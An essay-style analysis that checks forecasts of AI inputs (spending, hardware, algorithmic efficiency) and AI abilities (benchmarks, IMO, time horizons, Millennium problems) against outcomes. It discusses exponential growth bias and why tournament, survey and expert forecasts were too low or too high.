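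Uncertainty about the growth rate can also make forecasts too high. Suppose compute is equally likely to grow twofold or eightfold each year. The average is fivefold, and ten years of fivefold growth would multiply compute by nearly 10 million. But a typical decade has five years of each kind, which multiplies compute by only about a million. The higher figure is the average over all possible decades, raised by a few in which growth is eightfold almost every year.

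*Hidden Skewness* tested how people handle this kind of growth in experiments that paid participants for accuracy. Most participants underestimated or completely ignored how lopsided the outcomes would be. Their estimates of the range of outcomes were much too narrow, and they placed the median too near the middle of that range. Feedback helped little. A forecaster who understands compounding could still make this mistake by multiplying an average growth rate by itself.

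### How late a biased forecast would be

Participants in the experiments mostly estimate how large a quantity will be, while AI forecasters usually estimate when something will happen. The table converts estimates of size into estimates of timing for compute that grows fivefold a year, and so reaches 3,125 times its present level in five years. It uses the strengths of bias found in the experiments, but this growth rate is far above any interest rate in Levy and Tasoff's questions, so the results are only illustrations.

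| How the forecaster treats growth | Rise expected in five years | Years expected until a 3,125-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 3,125-fold | 5 |
| Median American in Levy and Tasoff's sample (s = 0.53) | About 305-fold | 7.1 |
| Typical Swiss student with the fast epidemic (β = 0.4) | 25-fold | 12.5 |
| Upper end of the typical 1975 range (β = 0.2) | 5-fold | 25 |
| No compounding at all (s = 0) | 21-fold | 781 |

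A large error in the predicted amount can correspond to a fairly small error in the predicted date. The median American in this table underestimates compute after five years by a factor of ten, but expects the 3,125-fold rise only two years later than it happens. Someone with a β of 0.2 expects it 20 years late, and only someone who ignores compounding altogether is wrong by centuries.

Exponential growth bias of ordinary strength could therefore make an expert's forecast of inputs several years or even decades too late, but it is a poor explanation for Hanson's forecast of two to four centuries. His respondents only judged past progress. Hanson himself extrapolated it linearly and defended that choice by appealing to diminishing returns, so the extrapolation came from a theory of progress rather than a failure to see how fast a known quantity would grow.

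## Forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms checked against outcomes

Participants in laboratory experiments extend series that the experimenters invented, usually within seconds. A closer test is whether skilled forecasters with months to think also underestimated the growth of real inputs to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about those inputs in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held with 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, who had top accuracy records in earlier tournaments. The others were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general.

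The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions goes with particular views about long-term risks. Participants argued in writing within teams, and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Each team summarised its reasons, so readers can see why a forecast was low.

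For each of three questions about inputs to AI, 31 or 32 superforecasters gave answers. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) converted the median answers into doubling and halving times. The table shows these alongside Epoch AI's estimates.

| Input | Superforecasters' median | Implied growth per year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024, then doubling every 8.4 years | 1.09× | About $60 million in 2023 and $490 million in 2025, with training costs rising 3.5× a year |
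| Computing power per dollar | Price halves every 4.1 years | 1.18× | 1.49× a year since 2023 |
| Efficiency of training an image classifier | Compute needed halves every 1.6 years | 1.54× | 2.5× a year (halving every 0.75 years) in the decade before the forecast |

All three forecasts were slower than Epoch AI's estimates, but the reasons were different in each case.

### Ten million dollars and a modest multiplier

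The spending forecast was the furthest off. Participants predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the largest run of 2023 at $61 million, based on a tentative guess about GPT-4. If costs then rose at the usual 3.5× a year, the largest run of 2024 cost about $210 million, six times the forecast. The forecast was probably too low even while participants could still change it, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. They had no way to know this, since OpenAI did not release the model until March 2023.

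The long-range forecast did worse. It had spending doubling every 8.4 years, from $35 million to about $57 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had already spent more than $300 million on Grok 4 in 2025.

An 8.4-year doubling time does not show that the forecasters were thinking exponentially, because adding about $10 million every year also leads from $35 million in 2024 to $300 million in 2050. Spending in 2030 would be $96 million with linear growth and $57 million with exponential growth. Developers were already spending more than either amount by 2025.

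The teams' written reasons help explain what went wrong. One team said its lower estimates, including its median, "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier", while its higher ones assumed fast growth until spending reached the limits of company budgets. Another team thought that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. From that starting point, $35 million in 2024 is a 3.5-fold rise over about two years, but costs have recently risen that much in one year. Multiplying today's cost by a modest number lets a forecaster avoid stating and defending a growth rate.

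Other participants considered an exponential trend and rejected it. In 2018 OpenAI had reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. One team calculated that, on that trend, a run in 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The team also noted that if the trend continued, a run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's entire budget.

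These were good reasons to think that OpenAI's trend had ended. But a later analysis with more data had found a doubling time of about six months, and the superforecasters' median forecast was 17 times as long. They seem to have replaced a trend that was too steep with almost no trend.

They also had specific reasons to expect a slowdown. Meta and Google were cutting costs in 2022. Research at DeepMind suggested that developers were running short of text to train language models on, and one team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla. Some suspected that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon stop paying for it. Cotra had forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025 but became less confident in that forecast after technology shares fell in 2022.

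Many participants doubted that spending would keep growing, so the low forecast was not simply a failure to see what compounding does. The doubt turned out to be wrong, but they could hardly have known that ChatGPT would appear a month after the tournament closed and attract a great deal of investment. Their confidence is harder to excuse. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' low and high forecasts correspond to spending growth of 6.4% and 11% a year. (The first rate is calculated from the low forecasts for 2024 and 2050 and the second from the high ones, so they are not a true range for the growth rate.) Epoch AI's range in mid-2023 was 34–91%, and it raised this to 146–246% that October.

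The experts did better on the starting point, with a median of $60 million for 2024, but hardly better on growth, where their range was 5.7–19.5%. Only 14 to 21 experts answered each input question, and no more than six of them specialised in AI, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI researchers forecast spending.

### Old prices

The hardware forecast is harder to judge because the result depends on which estimate it is compared with. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. In mid-2023 Hadshar found that this was already too low, since an Epoch AI estimate for current chips was above the forecasters' 90% range. But Epoch AI also published a figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2023, based on what chips actually achieve in large training runs, and by that measure the forecast was not too low. The tournament question was about a chip's retail price and rated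 speed, which favours the first comparison.

The teams' written comments give clearer evidence of a mistake. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used "faulty data". Many participants had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article cited in the question, and so predicted future prices that were worse than those already available.

This kind of error is unrelated to how people think about growth, but it throws forecasts off by more years when growth is slow. A forecaster who starts from double the actual price will be late by one halving time, which is 4.1 years at the pace the superforecasters expected and 1.7 years at the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

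It is too early to judge the 4.1-year halving time because it covers 2024 to 2050. Chip performance per dollar improved more slowly than that until mid-2024 and much faster afterwards. Participants who expected slow improvement mentioned the end of Moore's law (the long-running trend of packing more transistors onto chips), physical limits and the risk of a war over Taiwan. None of these concerns is unreasonable over 26 years.

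### Is 44-fold a rate?

The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For the question about algorithms, participants forecast how large this factor would be by 2024 and 2030. One team extended the trend to get 382 for 2024 and 9,768 for 2030.

Another team was sceptical, writing that "a rate of 44X is often very hard to sustain" and that such levels "usually revert to the mean". But 44× is the total gain over seven years. The annual rate is about 1.72×, which sounds much less remarkable. Reversion to the mean is also a poor reason to expect a slowdown here. It applies when luck has pushed a measurement unusually high, as when an athlete has one outstanding season, and seven years of fairly steady gains are unlikely to be luck.

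This argument influenced the median less than one might expect. A halving time of 1.6 years means a gain of 1.54× a year, only somewhat below the trend. Between 2024 and 2030 that compounds to 13-fold, compared with 26-fold if the old trend continued. The same people who forecast 9% annual growth for spending forecast 54% for algorithms, where they had a measured exponential trend to work from.

The trend the forecasters were given was probably too slow. Epoch AI later cited an estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year, based on a wider set of image classifiers. Even the low end of that estimate's 80% interval, 1.75× a year, is above the superforecasters' median.

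Some participants expected slow progress for reasons specific to this question. For example, nobody had submitted new results to OpenAI's public list, so the recorded figure might not change even if algorithms kept improving. This was sensible reasoning, but it makes the forecast a weaker guide to what people expected of AI algorithms in general.

### From slow inputs to late dates

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a model that shows how much spending, hardware and algorithms matter when forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model estimates how much compute it would take to train a system whose writing an expert could not reliably tell from human work, even over the length of a scientific paper. It then projects all three inputs forward to calculate when developers could afford that much effective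 compute, and uses that date as its forecast.

Hadshar replaced the model's figures for spending and algorithms with the tournament's.

| Inputs | Median date | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's | 2036 | 70% |
| XPT experts' | 2052 | 49% |
| XPT superforecasters' | 2065 | 38% |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the median back by 29 years, even though their hardware forecast was left out because it did not match anything in the model. Growth in spending made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithms. With later changes to the inputs and the estimated compute requirement, Epoch AI got a median of 2029. It describes the model as an extrapolation of past trends, not its staff's overall view.

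However, slow growth in the inputs they forecast explains only part of the superforecasters' scepticism. Asked directly at the end of the tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the Direct Approach gives 53% with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI demandingly, as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and most participants probably did not accept that enough compute would by itself lead to such growth.

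Their direct answers were not very consistent either. The median chance they gave for such growth by 2100 was 3%, lower than the chance they gave for 2070, even though growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100.

### The biological anchors report

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is a useful contrast because she reasoned in exponentials throughout. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, based on "anchors" such as the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime and the computation in all of evolution. She then forecast the same three inputs as the XPT and worked out when developers could afford to train such a system.

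Her best guess gave a 46% chance that they could do so by 2050, and 2050 was also her overall median. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040. Neither year has arrived, so the view that her medians were too late rests on how capable AI already is, but her inputs can be checked now.

Her spending forecast was much more accurate than the superforecasters', which was too low. She predicted that the largest training run by 2025 would cost $1 billion, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Putting the superforecasters' inputs into her model gives a median of about 2090, according to Hadshar.

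In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander examined why the report's forecast date now looks late. He relied on John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's 2023 model against Epoch AI's data. Davidson's model starts from Cotra's approach and adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research.

According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7× a year, with 3.6× coming from more compute and 3.0× from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6× in total, with only 1.3× from algorithms. Alexander considers their forecasts for spending and hardware prices fairly close, and thinks their dates were too late mainly because they underestimated algorithmic progress.

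The assumed total of 3.6× looks like a mistake, because it is the same as the actual growth of compute alone. Cotra expected spending to double every two years from 2025 to 2040 (1.41× a year) and the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years (1.32×). Multiplying these by 1.3× for algorithms gives only 2.4× a year. Crox's comparison for Davidson's model was about 12× against 2.5×.

Alexander estimates that effective compute has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. If it grows by a factor of g each year, this takes 12 / log₁₀ g years.

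| Growth in effective compute per year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4× (Cotra's inputs for 2025–2040) | 31 | 2051 |
| 3.6× (Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson) | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7× (Alexander's figure from Epoch AI's data) | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 50× (Epoch AI's latest figures, 5× for compute and 10× for algorithms) | 7 | 2027 |

Cotra forecast that spending would double about every six months until 2025 and grow more slowly after that, so on her schedule the twelve orders of magnitude would take roughly 25 years. That slowdown has not started. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's total compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×.

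Algorithms therefore explain less of the gap between 2.4× and 10.7× than Alexander suggests. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 56% of it, and faster growth in compute accounts for the other 44%. Cotra forecast a slowdown in spending too early, though spending may still slow well before 2040, since no company can triple it every year for long.

### Linear thinking and a wrong growth rate

A forecaster who expects inputs to grow linearly makes a far larger error than one who expects exponential growth but picks the wrong rate. Suppose effective compute rose from 1 to 10.7 units last year and keeps multiplying by 10.7 each year. It would take 11.7 years to grow from 1 unit to a trillion. A forecaster who expects it to multiply by 3.6 each year would predict 21.6 years, less than twice the true figure. One who expects it to increase by 9.7 units each year would predict about 100 billion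 years.

The two errors also need different corrections. The linear forecaster has to switch to a logarithmic scale. Cotra was already using one and needed better data on the slope, so advice to think exponentially would not have changed her date.

The superforecasters' spending forecast is somewhere in between. At 9% a year, linear and exponential growth differ little over the first several years, so the error came mainly from choosing 9% when the true figure was about 250%.

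### Why the algorithm forecast was low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on the 44-fold gain that the XPT participants also used, which corresponds to a halving time of about 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2–3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving image classifiers but not on a transformative AI that did not exist yet, so progress towards it should be slower.

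The superforecasters adjusted less than she did and were closer to the truth on algorithms, though they were much further from it on spending. This is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which some people understand exponential growth and others do not.

The adjustment should have gone the other way. Alexander points out that measured algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with few ways left to do it using less compute, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

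A review of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, had suggested a reason for this difference. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older design, grows roughly as compute to the power 0.18. Between training runs of 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, it would grow by a factor of about 150. An estimate from models as small as AlexNet misses nearly all of this growth. Three such improvements on the way to human-level AI would combine to give a factor of several million.

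Cotra's estimate that algorithms improve 1.3× a year was probably too low, even if the true rate is only 2×, the bottom of Epoch AI's 80% interval. If algorithms improve 2× a year and compute grows 3.6× a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take 14 years.

### Disputes about what went wrong

Some critics had already noticed that the result depended heavily on a few weak inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added that its forecast for algorithms came from one paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who had two more years of data than Cotra, predicted faster algorithmic progress. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates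 as early as today's typical forecast, and using a range of growth rates would have raised that chance.

Alexander also reports that correcting the inputs in Davidson's model brings its date for AGI forward to 2030. In Crox's calculation, however, faster inputs alone moved the date only from 2040 to 2034. The rest of the change came from his judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implies that full automation needs much less compute than Davidson had assumed.

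Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole method because he did not trust the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defended the report as a tool for informing timelines. That description fits Crox's use of Davidson's version, since he could replace the inputs and keep the structure.

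Alexander thinks that no such change of approach has happened and that reasoning models were too small a step to count. This is debatable, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more than twice as fast since those models appeared, and Cotra's forecast could represent such a jump only as faster algorithmic progress.

Some readers of his essay suspected that social pressure had influenced Cotra's forecast. They argued that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. There is no good way to test this, but she knew of only two systematic studies of algorithmic progress, so she had little data to choose from.

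Cotra had guessed that the machine learning of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, that few of these comparisons have anything to do with the algorithms of 2020, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

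If that is right, it is unclear from which year to start counting algorithmic progress. At 1.3× a year, starting 20 years earlier changes the remaining distance by 2.3 orders of magnitude, which is tolerable in a forecast this rough. At 3× a year, the rate Alexander considers correct, it changes the distance by 9.5 of the twelve orders of magnitude.

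## Forecasts of AI abilities checked against outcomes

A forecaster can be wrong about inputs, such as compute, but right about AI's abilities, or the reverse. For example, someone who underestimates future compute may also overestimate what each unit of it will achieve, and so predict abilities correctly. Many of the best-known forecasts of abilities were too low, but several were close and some were far too high.

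### Test scores and a gold medal

XPT participants also predicted AI's scores on three tests of language models. MATH contains competition problems for school students, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Participants also predicted when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, which AI systems did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

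| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If they were as closely linked as the forecasts allow, the superforecasters' chance for all four would be 2.3%, their lowest figure for any single outcome.

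Forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for experienced forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests as of June 30, 2022. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%, and they predicted it would rise to 12.7%. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

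The same forecasters, using the same method over the same year, badly underestimated language models but did much better on images and video. They predicted 73.0% on a test of recognising actions in videos, and the result was 75.3%. On a test of resistance to deliberately altered images, they predicted 70.4%, slightly above the result of 66.6%. Minerva appeared soon after the XPT began, so XPT participants could have learned from Minerva's result before they submitted their final forecasts.

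### Fifteen programming problems

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey, conducted between November 20 and December 20, 2025, that asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. The paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

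The jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth 6.7 points. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The median expert was in effect predicting two solved problems in 2026 and five by 2030.

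GPT-5.2 solved five problems, three of which other models had already solved. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in six. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because it was for the best score by any model, which can no longer be less than 33%.

### The Riemann hypothesis

LEAP's panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert's estimates in August and September 2025 were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems.

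The experts' forecast of about 10% was for both a proof and a decision by the Clay Institute, and only the proof came almost at once. Under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. A proof from November 2026 cannot meet these conditions before late 2028, so the correct answer for 2027 will be "no". The institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the prize problem that mathematicians had already solved. A similar delay would make the answer for 2030 "no" as well.

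In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that he put only 2% on 2027 because of the rules. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast will earn an excellent score even though the proof arrived more than a year before that deadline.

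The panelists' written reasons are a better guide to what they thought of AI's mathematical ability. According to LEAP, those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who thought his company could solve one of the problems within about 18 months. Those with low forecasts doubted that current AI could produce deep new concepts. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems, a judgement that the prize rules do not excuse.

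Many of the low forecasters also argued from the past rate of one solution in 25 years. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost match the median expert's forecasts. This may be a coincidence, since the two-year rule lowered some answers and the expectation that AI would help raised others. But a constant rate means that the expected number of solutions grows in a straight line, which leaves out any improvement in AI.

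### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, the longest time horizon METR had reported, at 50% reliability, was 4 hours and 49 minutes. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours.

Cotra withdrew this forecast within two months, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months left, she no longer thought it plausible that AI would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

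METR could not use those tasks to tell a 24-hour horizon from a 100-hour one, because their results are unreliable above 16 hours. In its November update, METR found that some abilities had continued to improve exponentially. If the horizon has doubled every four months since February, it should now be about 68 hours. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the horizon would now be 30 hours. The January median was therefore almost certainly too low, though the March guess may prove somewhat high.

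Cotra based her January forecast on an exponential trend. She reasoned that the horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which gave just under 20 hours, and added some in case the trend had become steeper. A linear forecast, repeating the gain made in 2025, would have given at most 9 hours and 38 minutes, because the horizon had never been longer than 4 hours and 49 minutes and so could not have gained more than that in the year. Her forecast required 2.3 doublings, while reaching 100 hours takes 4.4.

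Cotra was closer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where she predicted a gain of 15 points, from 154 in January to 169 by December. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of 20 points. Cotra had estimated that 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. If that conversion is roughly right, models have already passed the 75% that LEAP's median expert predicted for 2030.

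In each of five areas, Cotra also named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of August 13.

AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got full marks. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. It had arguably managed one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but some people doubted that they could explain the results well enough to write the papers. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

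Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities look more accurate than that suggests. They imply that AI would manage four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by August it had managed about three and one, respectively.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

In a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends, forecasters predicted the results of several tests well. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than most experts did.

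| Question | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
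| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting levels for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results for OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open. Before the announcement, the levels were 55% and 2%, so people who answered early had to predict a much larger rise.

Respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for sensible reasons. Some noted that developers trained their models with this test in mind. Others expected the score to climb quickly, as scores often do in the middle of an S-curve, and to level off near 90%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the score down to about 80%. But on its page about the test, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI found in a 2026 audit that many questions had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. Flaws in the test may therefore explain part of the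 error.

On Cybench, some respondents said the test was hard but did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny.

The odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) make these tests easier to compare. The median forecasts implied that the odds would rise by a factor of 2.1 on FrontierMath (the actual factor was 2.2), 2.9 on SWE-bench Verified (actual 1.7), 3.0 on Cybench (actual 8.5) and 4.6 on OSWorld (actual 8.2). Progress was much more uneven across the tests than respondents expected. Four tests are a small sample, but the main difficulty seems to have been predicting where AI would improve quickly.

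The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low by almost half, and much of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey page gave combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times 12) as $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. Applying the same multiplier to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which removes about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other half comes from the multiplier being too low, since revenue rose 4.8-fold.

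Cotra, who came third in this survey, made the same mistake. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she predicted about $17 billion, probably by multiplying the survey page's starting figure. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her errors point against the common claim that AI improves quickly on tests and slowly in practical use.

Forecasts of wider effects varied in accuracy. Respondents greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised it. They thought increases were more likely than not for hacking (60%) and for models acting on their own (65%), and OpenAI raised those ratings too.

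### Milestones in the expert surveys

The surveys of machine learning researchers that supplied the share-of-the-way estimates also included forecasts for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Scott Alexander checked them in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found the 2016 forecasts "just right". By his count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast, and six had come late or were overdue. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right. The only milestone outside their 90% range was beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done.

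The 2022 survey asked mostly different researchers the same questions, and their forecasts were very inaccurate. AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast dates. Eight were reached before the start of the researchers' 90% range. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had placed between four and ten years away. The researchers did not expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019.

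Alexander suspects that many respondents had no model of progress and chose a delay that sounded reasonable. He compares this to "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away. The median shift in forecast dates between the two surveys was three years. It would have been zero if respondents had held to fixed dates, and six years if they had always picked the same delay.

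Alexander's conclusion about the 2016 survey also depended on when he checked it. A milestone is overdue as soon as its forecast date passes, but it counts as early only once AI has reached it, so in 2023 forecasts for distant dates could not yet count as mistakes. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. AI did so in 2026, 40 years before the first forecast date and 11 years before the second.

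Even among the milestones that AI had reached by 2023, the surveys poorly predicted the order. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the actual order and the order expected by researchers surveyed in 2022. Those researchers expected the Angry Birds milestone first.

### Forecasts that were too early

Some of the founders of AI research made forecasts that were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years, but robots still cannot do much ordinary physical work.

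In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the exponential trend in computing power and expected a supercomputer to match the human brain's computing power before 2010. By his estimate of the brain, supercomputers did so in the early 2000s, but nobody had human-level AI to run on them. Anyone who took his hardware forecast as a date for human-level AI would have been too early, even though they correctly assumed exponential growth in computing power.

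More recent optimistic forecasts have been more accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified again fell short of the forecast. *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

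The 65% figure gives equal weight to each kind of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about compute. The authors were grading their own work, so it counts in their favour that they chose the least flattering figure.

Their published graph of time horizons also contained a mistake. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph but at 104% of the pace in the model behind it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall figure to 70–90%, but by then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow one, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

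Other forecasts of fast progress have also run late. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably strong. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was just over two. Models reached eight hours about six months later, so even this miss was small. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It finds that AI revenue is well behind the roughly $100 billion a year that the essay sketched.

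The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest published record of yearly predictions. It rates 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Such predictions mostly say that something will happen within the next year, and the ones that fail are usually wrong because it did not happen in time. A list like this therefore tends to make forecasters look too bold. They can more easily look too timid in surveys about the year a distant milestone will be reached.

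### Why the forecasts missed

Exponential growth bias should make forecasts too low, especially for quantities that multiply quickly. The results of the 2025 survey match this pattern, but the respondents' written reasons do not. Respondents were close on several test scores, which cannot pass 100%, and underestimated revenue by half. Yet many expected revenue to grow two- or threefold a year, so they were accounting for compounding but at too low a rate. Cotra's 24-hour forecast also assumed compounding at too low a rate.

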